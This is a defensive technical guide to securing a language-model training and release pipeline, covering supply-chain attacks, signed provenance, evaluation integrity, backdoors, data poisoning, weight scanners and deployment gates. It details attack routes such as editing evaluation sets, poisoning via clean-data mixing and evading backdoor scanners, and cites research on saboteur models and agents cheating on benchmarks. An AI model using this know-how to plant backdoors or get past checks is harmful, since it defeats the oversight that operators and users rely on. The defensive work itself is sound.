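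The system also replays a random sample of updates and compares the results. Each replay covers a single update from an exact saved state, which avoids the usual problem with repeating a training run. If the system relied only on replay and checked each update with probability p, an attacker who falsified k updates would escape detection with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, ten false updates would go unnoticed about 90% of the time, and 500 would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time. Random replay is therefore weakest against an attacker who needs to falsify only a few updates.

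Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs that split the model across GPUs and machines. With their method, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a trainer prove each update mathematically, are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and the support model has 800 times as many. Their method's speed depends on a weaker assumption, that the trainer cannot imitate or alter the obfuscated program that signs the records on the trainer's machine.

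Practitioners at the September 2025 summit had raised the idea of attesting individual training steps. They also wanted to record where training data came from and to connect platforms such as Hugging Face to existing provenance formats. Rahman and colleagues don't specify whether a step means a stage such as fine-tuning or a single weight update. The difference matters because participants already struggled with the volume of in-toto and SLSA records, and attesting every update in a run of 10,000 would add 10,000 more. One record per stage would suit the support company, which mainly needs to trace its own work, but a record per update makes more sense when an outsider doesn't trust the trainer.

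### The TanStack attack

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions whose provenance was valid in every field. TanStack maintains popular open-source JavaScript libraries, which its GitHub release job published to npm using an OIDC token.

The attack began a day earlier, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*. An outsider proposed a harmless-looking change, and a misconfigured workflow ran the outsider's code with the main repository's privileges. That code planted files in a cache that the release job also used. When maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release job loaded the planted files. The attackers' code then took the job's identity token and published directly to npm.

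According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), attackers uploaded 84 malicious package versions, two for each of 42 TanStack packages, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. They didn't steal an npm password or edit the release workflow. The provenance records for these versions correctly identified TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, as the records for genuine versions did.

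The malware was a worm that stole credentials from machines that installed it and published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including client libraries that programs use to call models from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral (2026) traced its case to a developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. The infected npm versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but on Linux the infected PyPI version started a credential stealer as soon as a program imported it.

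### SLSA's reply

SLSA said the malicious packages' attestations had valid signatures but the builder wasn't level 3, contrary to several reports that described them as valid level 3 attestations. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, which doesn't require isolation. The attack broke three level 3 rules: a build must not poison a cache that another build uses, access the platform's secrets, or influence the environment of a later build. A platform that enforced those rules would have blocked the attackers' route through the cache.

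This is correct, but partly by definition, since a platform that lets one build poison another's cache can't be level 3. It helps users only if they can tell which level a builder meets. The `builder.id` field is supposed to show this, yet the news reports got the level wrong, eight months after the summit's participants described the same confusion. A draft extension to SLSA would add levels for the build environment, so users could also check the machine image and the computing platform underneath it.

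The SLSA project also concedes that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, the record will be accurate but the package will still be bad, and no rule about the record can fix that. In the TanStack attack, a check for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have passed. The misconfigured workflow that let the attackers in is outside SLSA's scope, as are excessive permissions. SLSA's newer Source Track, which records whether people reviewed a change, addresses malicious code that someone merges, but TanStack's maintainers never merged the attackers' code.

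The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both runs that published packages ended in failure. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, and estimates that this could have shortened the exposure by hours. Detection would have improved less, because outside researchers spotted the packages within about 20 minutes. An attacker who left the tests intact wouldn't have triggered the alert.

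The support company could suffer the same attack if its train job shared a cache of Python libraries with a workflow that tests outsiders' proposals. The training record wouldn't show it, because SLSA's format doesn't list a job's exchanges with caches and treats them as part of the trusted builder. The company should give the train job its own cache and wipe the GPU machine between runs. If an attacker still got through, TanStack's remedy of publishing clean versions from the same source would be harder to copy, because the company would have to pay for another training run. Comparing the old and new weights wouldn't show what the attacker had changed, so the company would have to look for the damage in the model's behavior.

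## Who controls the tests, and what tests can miss

The support company uses the evaluate job to check a model's behaviour for damage, and Chika reads the report. The report is of little use if whoever produced the model can also influence the test.

### Separating the trainer from the tester

Suppose the company requires correct answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions, and a candidate model gets 880 right. An attacker who controls the training job and can edit the evaluation set could raise the model's score to just over 90% by deleting 23 of the 120 questions it failed. If the attacker can edit the pass mark, they could lower it to 88%. If they can edit the report, they could change the score directly.

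The access table blocks the train job from the evaluation set and the reports, but it doesn't protect the pass mark or the scoring script. If both are in the source code store, Ana could change the training code and its test in one proposal, and Ben might mistake a new pass mark for routine maintenance. The company can move the scoring script and the pass mark to a separate repository that Ana can't change.

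The training job shouldn't be able to read the test questions either, because it could train on the answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes this risk for AI agents that train models. The agents built for the paper improve a model's scores on fixed safety benchmarks, and the paper examines whether they try to cheat, for example by using benchmark data secretly so that the training method still passes an automated review.

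The evaluate job needs to read the weights but not write them. If it could do both, a thief with its credential could upload a bad model and sign a passing report for it. With read-only access, the thief can still sign a false report, but someone else has to supply the bad model.

Loading a candidate can also be dangerous. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide malware in model files, so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Inside the evaluate job, that malware could write a passing report. The support company's weight files use safetensors, a format designed to hold only data, which blocks the simplest form of this attack. It is still safer to run the candidate in one process and score its answers and sign the report in another.

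### A signed test result

The evaluate job can record its result in an in-toto statement, the format that also carries model signatures. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires a subject, which lists the artifacts and their digests, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, an index of software packages, lists the fields of the test-result predicate, including the outcome, the configuration and the tests that passed. For the support model, a simplified result might look like this:

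```
subject
  model-00001-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     5a0d…
  model-00002-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     c338…
  model-00003-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     e7b2…
  model-00004-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     04f9…

predicate (test result)
  result              PASSED
  configuration
    evaluation set    sha256     a61b…
    test code         gitCommit  70e2…
    pass mark         sha256     2e95…
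    system prompt     sha256     c40d…
  passedTests         refunds, privacy, refusals

signed by             evaluate job
```

The configuration includes the system prompt because the same weights can behave differently under another prompt. If the company plans to deploy a quantized copy, it should test that copy, since quantization can activate hidden behaviour. CoSAI suggests computing a single root digest for a model, which would let the company record one digest with the result instead of four.

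A related format, SLSA's *Verification summary*, records only the verdict, PASSED or FAILED, with the verifier's identity, the time, and the digest of the policy that the verifier applied. If the pass mark is part of that policy, lowering it from 90% to 88% changes the digest.

These digests help only if the release job compares them with expected values. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the evaluate job could run an easy test and produce a signed, accurate record of a pass.

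### When new weights inherit an old pass

Suppose the evaluate job's report names the model only by a version label, `v12`. A model that failed its tests could then reach production as follows:

1. On Monday the evaluate job tests the weights labelled `v12` and signs a report that `v12` passed.
2. On Tuesday an attacker who can move labels points `v12` to an older candidate that failed.
3. On Wednesday the release job looks up `v12`, finds the signed pass and promotes the older candidate.

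The signatures on the report and on the older weights are both valid. If the report had included file digests, the release job would have hashed the files it was about to promote and found only a failing report for them.

This can happen by accident too. If a training run crashes and Ana uploads the results of a second run under the same label, the old weights' passing result now appears to apply to the new weights. Labels for the test inputs cause a similar problem, because a report that `v12` passed `refund-tests` doesn't show whether someone removed the hard questions first.

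Every retrained model has new digests, so the company has to run the evaluate job again, including some tests it might have preferred to skip. Running the job is usually much cheaper than training the model.

### Could good tests replace identity checks?

An engineer might object that a model that passes good tests is safe to deploy, whoever trained it, because its behaviour affects customers and its history does not. This argument depends on three assumptions: that only behaviour matters, that the company deploys the model it tested, and that the tests would reveal any harmful behaviour.

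For tampering, we can reasonably assume that only the model's behaviour matters. If an attacker changes some weights but this never affects what the model does, customers lose nothing. A model's history matters for other reasons, such as whether the company had the right to use the training data.

Tests can't show that the company deploys the model it tested. The release job has to compare digests and confirm that the report came from the evaluate job, so the company needs identity checks on testing and release in any case. The engineer could still argue for dropping the checks from data preparation and training.

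That narrower argument depends on the tests revealing harmful behaviour, which is unlikely if the model has a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 billion billion possible four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about 185,000 years.

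Ordinary benchmark scores may not reveal the backdoor either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean ones on four common benchmarks. For every type of attack, the average score stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Scores on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA moved by up to 10% in some cases, so a tester who checked individual benchmarks would have had a clue.

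### The undetectable-backdoor theorems

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be found by any feasible search, including methods smarter than trying every phrase. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

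One theorem covers testers who can query the classifier but not inspect it. It applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. The firm builds a signature verifier into the classifier, which then treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ:

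- If σ is a valid signature of m, the classifier returns the output the firm wants.
- Otherwise, it returns the original classifier's output.

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, so the bank can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Someone who inspected the network might spot the verifier, which this construction isn't designed to hide.

Another theorem covers testers who can see all the weights, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer. One version applies to classifiers of this form:

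h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The training program draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Telling these gᵢ apart from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie newer forms of cryptography.

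The attacker can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while using the agreed code and data. A provenance record that lists the right commit and dataset therefore wouldn't expose it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers or require proof that the trainer drew them honestly.

The support model is a different kind of network from the one covered by the theorem about visible weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, and pre-trained models don't fit that description. Researchers have extended such guarantees to some deeper networks. For language models, though, the known method relies on a way of scrambling programs that *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as far from practical.

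An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern.

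The result doesn't give the defender those examples, which are hard to get before an attack. It also doesn't cover specially crafted training inputs, tampering with randomness, or secrets written directly into the weights.

Someone who can write to the candidate registry could upload weights with a built-in verifier that no set of test questions would reveal, which weakens the case for dropping identity checks on training. The company pushes attackers towards poisoned data, which is easier to defend against, by letting only the train job write to the registry and only reviewed code control the train job.

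### How poisoned data escapes notice

Poisoning is still a serious threat in practice. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

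Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The support company therefore can't rely on a large volume of genuine conversations to make poisoned ones ineffective.

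Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists for requests without the name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other prompts.

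They found the same effect in other experiments. The percentages show how often the unwanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| number lists from a German-speaking model | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| obsolete bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| examples of gaming a grading script | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
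| mislabelled handwritten digits | reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to either, and it tends to favour the task. Clean lists show the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this in a simple regression model:

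L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the behaviour that appears with the trigger, nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent training's tendency to stay close to the original model. With the paper's values of 50 and 1,500, and q = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises L from 3% to 76%. This resembles the German result, but the paper chose the constants for illustration, so the formula explains the general pattern and doesn't predict exact rates.

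Suppose a thief with the prepare job's credential adds poisoned conversations that all contain the same customer name. If the company fine-tuned a trial model on that batch alone, it might find nothing wrong. The company could then create the backdoor itself by mixing the batch with thousands of genuine conversations. Testing the final model would catch the backdoor only if a test question included that customer name.

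In the German experiment, removing the trigger or replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data eliminated the effect. Producing the effect in Qwen3-8B took about 500 poisoned examples. The language-model experiments used only two small models and purpose-built data, so nobody yet knows how often the effect occurs by chance or in larger models. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

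### When an authorized person trains a harmful model

Conversely, identity checks can pass a harmful model if it was built through the approved process. Suppose Ana adds examples that teach the support model to talk customers out of refunds they are owed. Ben finds the examples polite and approves them, and the train job runs from `main` on the company's own machine. The job's token, the signature and the provenance record are all correct, so the identity checks pass the harmful model.

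Weaknesses may also be unintentional. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a weakness without having tampered with the pipeline, and no identity check would find it.

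Behavioural tests can catch some of these models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, if the same authorized job had produced all five, checking their signatures could not have separated the saboteurs from the benign models.

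### Scanning weights for hidden behaviour

Some researchers look for backdoors in the model itself, so they don't have to guess the trigger. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020, found that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. Reese and colleagues report that this analysis becomes much less effective on large models. Methods that search for the trigger did better as models grew but needed more computing power.

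Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to look for the trigger. It prompts a model with special tokens from the model's chat format, which can make the model reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then ranks the fragments, partly by whether they dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's detection rates for backdoors with a fixed output.

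Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 tokens as possible triggers and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and translate the main differences into words. Khilar starts from the same subtraction but looks for tokens to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive compared with several clean fine-tunes.

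| Method | Tested on | Result | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters | detected 36 of 41 backdoored models; flagged 0 of 13 clean ones | the weights |
| Hughes and colleagues | 28 combinations of model and attack, up to 70 billion parameters | ranked the trigger first in 14 | the weights and the behaviour to look for |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 12 settings on a 4-billion-parameter model | ranked a revealing word in the top ten in 11 | the base model |
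| Khilar | 14 backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 | the base model and about five clean fine-tunes |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger among their candidates, so they measured whether a defender could recognize it rather than find it from scratch. Three gradient-based search methods never found it. Petrowitsch and colleagues needed to know the revealing word to score their method, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it in a list.

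Microsoft's result is the most practical of the four, but 13 clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft warns that the scanner is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. It recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence.

Attackers who know how a backdoor detection method works can often evade it. Khilar added a scan's detection statistic to the training loss as a penalty, and the scan then failed on every model tested while the backdoor still worked every time. Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a backdoor from their weight comparison by rearranging the model's internal units. Methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs still found it, but they failed after a different change to the training.

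These evasions require control of the training code or the weights. A customer who can only add text to the training data can't change the loss function or rearrange the model's units, so access controls make the scanners harder to evade. The scanners that compare models also need a genuine base model and earlier fine-tunes that are free of backdoors. The support company has a vetted copy of the base model, but it has to rely on signatures, provenance records and past tests to decide which of its earlier fine-tunes are clean enough to use.

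## Checking identity before a model moves to production

Signatures, provenance records and test reports can stop a bad release only if a program checks them and can refuse to deploy the model. With identity-aware promotion, a model version advances only if this release gate can verify who wrote and reviewed its code, which job built it, who tested it and who approved it.

Many pipelines check only whether the caller has permission to promote a model. At the support company, for example, the release job might copy the four weight files from the candidate registry to the production registry, or move the label "current" from one version to another. In either case, a thief with the release job's credential can put any weights into production. Identity-aware promotion requires both that permission and evidence about the particular version, signed by principals other than the one requesting the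 release.

### The gate, step by step

Suppose a training run has produced candidate `v14`, and the company wants to release it with a system prompt and a serving configuration. The gate works through these steps and refuses the release if a check fails or any evidence is missing:

1. Look up `v14` once, fetch the files and compute one digest each for the weights, the prompt and the serving configuration. Use only these digests from here on.
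2. Verify the signature on the weights and confirm that the signer is the train workflow on `main`.
3. Compare the provenance record with the expected builder, repository, branch, workflow, settings, dataset and base model.
4. Find signed evidence that two people agreed to the commits that the training code and the configuration came from.
5. Find a passing report from the evaluate job for exactly these weights, prompt and configuration. Confirm that the job used the expected questions, scoring code and pass mark.
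6. Find Chika's signed approval of the same three digests.
7. Check that nobody has revoked the model and that its release number is not below the current minimum.
8. Sign and store a record of the decision, with the evidence and the version of the rules. Record refusals too.
9. Give the production servers the three digests, not the name `v14`.

The gate looks up the name only once because an attacker may be able to point it at a different model. If the gate checked `v14` at 10:00 and the servers looked it up again at 10:02, someone who changed where the name pointed at 10:01 could have one model checked and another deployed.

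The repository and the builder rarely change, so an administrator can list their expected values. The dataset changes with each batch of conversations, so the gate takes the expected dataset digest from the prepare job's signed record.

SLSA recommends comparing at least the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with their expected values, and rejecting any parameter the verifier doesn't recognize. Suppose someone adds an optional setting to the train workflow, `extra_data`, that lets whoever starts a run add another dataset. An attacker could use it without changing any familiar field, and a gate that ignored unfamiliar fields would accept the model.

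The verifier also keeps its own list of builders and the highest build level at which it trusts each one. In SLSA's sample configuration, one builder claims level 3, but the verifier trusts it only up to level 2.

Anyone who can edit the expected values can get past the gate without forging any evidence. SLSA gives the example of an attacker who adds `evil/my-package` to the accepted repositories, and recommends two-party review for such changes. The support company could keep these values in the separate repository that holds its pass mark, which Ana can't change. Another option is trust on first use, which accepts the first version of a model and raises an alert when a later record differs. This takes little work to set up, but if the first model came from the wrong place, genuine models would trigger the alert.

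### The rule as code

One program verifies the signatures and computes the digests, then passes the results to a policy engine. The core of the rule looks like this in Rego, Open Policy Agent's language:

```
package promotion

default allow := false

allow if {
    # which job built the weights, and from what
    input.build.weights == input.release.weights
    input.build.signer == data.expected.train_workflow
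    input.build.builder == data.expected.builder
    input.build.parameters == data.expected.parameters
    input.build.base_model == data.expected.base_model
    input.build.dataset == input.prepare.dataset
    input.prepare.signer == data.expected.prepare_workflow

    # who reviewed the training code and the configuration
    reviewed(input.build.commit)
    reviewed(input.config_commit)

    # who tested this exact combination
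    input.test.release == input.release
    input.test.signer == data.expected.evaluate_workflow
    input.test.setup == data.expected.test_setup
    input.test.result == "PASSED"

    # who approved it
    input.approval.release == input.release
    input.approval.signer in data.expected.approvers

    # whether it is still acceptable
    input.approval.number >= data.minimum_number
    is_array(data.revoked)
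    not input.release.weights in data.revoked
}

reviewed(commit) if {
    some summary in input.source_summaries
    summary.commit == commit
    summary.issuer == data.expected.source_platform
    summary.repository == data.expected.repository
    "refs/heads/main" in summary.branches
    summary.result == "PASSED"
    "ORG_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEW" in summary.levels
}
```

Here `input` holds the verified evidence, `data` holds the company's expected values, and `input.release` holds the three digests. Every line inside `allow` must be true. If the test report is missing, the comparisons that use it have no value and the engine returns the default, `false`.

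The `is_array` line guards against an exception to that behaviour. In Rego, `not` followed by a condition with no value evaluates to true. Without the line, an attacker could make every revoked model acceptable again by deleting the revocation list.

The release number comes from Chika's signed approval, so an attacker can't renumber an old model. The rule checks that an authorized person approved the release, but not whether that person is independent of the code's author.

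### Evidence that people reviewed the code

A provenance record shows which commit the train job used, but not whether anyone reviewed it. SLSA (2025) added a Source Track for this purpose in version 1.2 of its specification, released in November 2025. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organization keeps its code in a version control system |
| 2 | The platform preserves each branch's history and records who changed it and when |
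| 3 | The platform enforces the organization's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

The gate needs level 4, because a model could meet level 3 without Ben's review. Level 4 requires two people to agree to a change, and the author counts as one, so Ana and Ben are enough. They have to agree on the final version, so if Ana edits the training script after Ben approves it, Ben has to review the edit too. An approval given in one repository or branch doesn't carry over to another.

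The platform that hosts the code issues a signed summary for each revision, and the `reviewed` function reads these summaries. SLSA's *Source* explains in its verification guidance that checking the issuer blocks false summaries from an unknown platform. Checking the commit, repository and branch stops an attacker from presenting a genuine summary that belongs to different code.

The specification permits values only up to 3 in the summary's level field, so a gate checking that field for level 4, the level that matters most here, has no standard value to match. However, organizations can add their own properties if the names begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. The support company could have its platform add `ORG_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEW` to each commit that met the two-person rule.

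Requiring evidence about the exact commit is safer than checking that the commit appears in the history of `main`. Suppose an attacker proposes two commits together. The first makes the training script load a hidden dataset, and the second removes that code. Ben's review page shows only the net difference, which contains nothing suspicious. After an ordinary merge, both commits are in the history of `main`, and the attacker can start a training run from the first. A gate that checked only for the commit in that history would accept the resulting model. SLSA's remedy is to combine each reviewed proposal into a single commit, so the intermediate version never enters the branch.

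Exceptions can also undermine the review rule. An administrator might switch off the review requirement, push a change and switch it back on. SLSA requires the platform to track each control continuously and restart the record after any lapse, but this helps only if administrators can't tamper with the record. SLSA also lets organizations exempt trusted robots, such as programs that update libraries, but its guidance on threats recommends two-person review even for robots' changes. The stricter advice suits the train job, because an attacker who took over an exempt robot could change the training code without Ben seeing it.

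The track doesn't address reviewers who collude, approve without reading or miss a disguised flaw. Evidence of level 4 review therefore rules out a change that Ana made alone, but doesn't show that the code is harmless.

### Enforcing the rule in the cluster

If the release job runs the gate, an attacker who controls that job can skip it. The company therefore needs a second check at deployment, outside the release job's control.

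Suppose the support model runs on a Kubernetes cluster, which starts containers in groups called pods. An admission controller is a program that checks requests to the cluster, such as a request to create a pod, before the cluster accepts them. Kubernetes (2023) describes how this works for signed container images. An administrator writes a policy and marks the part of the cluster it applies to. When someone tries to create a pod there, the controller checks the image against the policy, and the cluster downloads the image only if it passes.

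Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* documents a program that can verify signatures and attestations on container images and apply Rego rules to the attestations' contents. The program also converts an image's tag into a digest, so that moving the tag later doesn't change which image runs. Kyverno, another policy engine, can require a signature from a particular workflow on a particular branch.

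Sigstore requires an image to satisfy every policy that matches it, but one valid signer is enough to satisfy a policy. If the support company lists the evaluate workflow and Chika as two signers in one policy, either signature admits the image, which an administrator could easily miss. To require both signatures, the company can write two policies or add a rule that checks for both.

By default, the controller checks images only in namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that an administrator has opted in. In those namespaces, it rejects images that match no policy. An intruder who can create a namespace could run an unsigned image in the new one, because the controller doesn't check new namespaces until they are opted in. Administrators can instead have the controller check every namespace they haven't excluded, though Sigstore warns that this may cause trouble in the cluster's system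 namespaces.

Google Cloud offers a similar service, Binary Authorization, for its Kubernetes platform and for Cloud Run, which runs containers without a cluster for customers to manage. Each stage of the pipeline signs the image's digest when it finishes, and the service checks the signatures before deployment. If an image fails, the service blocks it and logs the reason.

According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, such a signature means that the image has completed a specific process. The company would use separate keys for building, testing and approval, and require all three. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, give an example policy that requires a trusted build, a vulnerability scan and a sign-off from testers. An attacker who takes over the scanner still can't deploy an image without the trusted build and the testers' sign-off. That protection disappears if one compromised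 account can use all three keys, so Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the verification keys and the signed statements in separate cloud projects.

Exemptions need the same care as the rules. Administrators can exempt an image from Binary Authorization by its digest or tag, or exempt a whole folder by its path. An exemption by tag covers whatever image the tag points to, so someone who can move the tag can deploy any image under it.

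The service also has a dry-run mode, which logs violations but lets the deployment go ahead. Lees and Chuvakin recall that Google began this way and found its operations staff spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically monitors briefly to confirm that the rules work, then enforces them. Lees and Chuvakin still suggest a dry run for companies adopting the service, to find existing workflows that would fail.

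Binary Authorization grew out of a check that Google built for Borg, its internal system for running containers. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how Google connects that check to workload identity. When someone submits a job, Borg's controller checks that the job's code and configuration meet the policy for the identity it will use. If they do, the controller issues the certificate that the job needs to prove its identity to other services. An unreviewed program therefore doesn't get the identity that would give it access to customers' data, even if the employee who submitted it is allowed to deploy jobs.

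Google repeats the check at least once a day on jobs that have already started. This matters for revocation, since the support company might deploy a model on Monday and discover only on Wednesday that someone had tampered with it. The daily check on Borg notifies the service's owners, and the equivalent in Google's cloud product writes a log entry, but somebody still has to remove the model.

Machine learning is one of the few areas where Google makes an exception. The Borg document notes that iterative development of machine-learning code doesn't lend itself to human review before each deployment. It says Google uses other controls to compensate but doesn't specify them.

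### Checking weights when the server loads them

An admission controller normally checks the container image, which holds the serving software. The 16 GB of weights are usually stored separately, and the software fetches them after the cluster admits the pod. If an attacker swaps a weight file, the image's digest stays the same and the admission check still passes.

The support company can solve this by putting the approved weights' digest in the pod's configuration and having the admission controller check it. The serving software then hashes the files it fetches and refuses to load them if the digests differ. This follows CoSAI's advice to check a model immediately before loading it.

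Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the model validation operator, a tool for checking who signed a model. An administrator specifies where the model and its signature are, which identity should have signed the model and which service issued that identity. When someone creates a pod with a particular label, the operator adds a container that must verify the model's signature before the main container starts. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

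The operator has several gaps that the support company would need to close:

- It checks only pods that carry the label when someone creates them. An attacker who can create pods can leave the label out, so a separate admission rule has to require it.
- It verifies the signature but not the test report or the approval. An old release, or a new candidate that failed its tests, would pass if the expected workflow had signed it.
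- It runs before the serving software loads the weights. If the storage remains writable, someone can change a file in between. Kubernetes also doesn't repeat the check when the main container crashes and restarts within the same pod.

The last risk is that the weights could change after they are checked. The company can address this by mounting a read-only copy that no other program can change, or by having the serving software verify the files on every load.

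Sigstore describes the operator as alpha software, although Red Hat lists the operator in its catalog of packaged products. Sigstore plans to connect the operator to the policy controller so that a cluster could reject a tampered model before admitting the pod. Sigstore is also exploring ways to package models like container images, which would let the controller verify a signed manifest without downloading all the weights. The server would still need to check the weights it downloads against that manifest.

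### System prompts and serving configuration

The prompt and the serving configuration need the same checks as the weights before they move to production. The configuration may specify which folder the weights come from, which adapters to add and whether to verify signatures at all. An attacker who can edit it could point the server at different weights and turn off the signature check that would have detected the swap.

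On Borg, Google's default policy requires configuration to go through the same review and submission process as code, so an employee can't change a command-line setting at deployment without review. The support company can apply this rule by keeping the prompt and the configuration in its source repository and deploying only versions that have passed the gate.

The file type should not decide whether a change needs review. SLSA describes a project that exempts documentation from review and treats any file ending in `.md` as documentation. An attacker then submits a malicious program named `help.md`. The support company would have a more direct problem if it kept its prompt in `system_prompt.md`, because anyone who can submit changes could rewrite the model's instructions without review.

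The company will probably change its prompt more often than its weights. If it adds a paragraph about a new refund policy, the evidence about the weights' origin remains valid. But the combination of prompt and weights is new, so the evaluate job has to run again and Chika has to approve the result. This slows down small edits, and staff may be tempted to move the prompt into a database they can edit from a web page. The server would then fetch text that the gate has not checked. A database can work if the server accepts only a prompt whose digest the gate has approved.

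Some parts of the prompt, such as a customer's name or a help article that the software looks up during the conversation, can't have a fixed digest. The gate can approve the template and the code that fills it in, but an attacker could still target the model through the inserted text.

### Seven attacks on the support model

The table shows what happens to seven attacks if the company runs the gate before release and repeats its checks in the cluster and on the servers.

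| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights in a registry | The digest check, because the new files don't match the signed manifest or the test report |
| The train job writes directly to production | The access policy; if someone has misconfigured it, the servers find no approval for those weights |
| Someone trains a model with unreviewed code | The source review check, because the commit has no summary showing two-party review |
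| An attacker moves "current" to a failed candidate | Deployment by digest, because the servers don't use the label |
| An attacker redeploys an old signed release | The minimum release number or the revocation list |
| Poisoned conversations arrive from the approved data source | No identity check; the behavioural tests may catch the result |
| An attacker hijacks the release job | The separate checks in the cluster and on the servers; nothing, if the gate runs only inside the release job |

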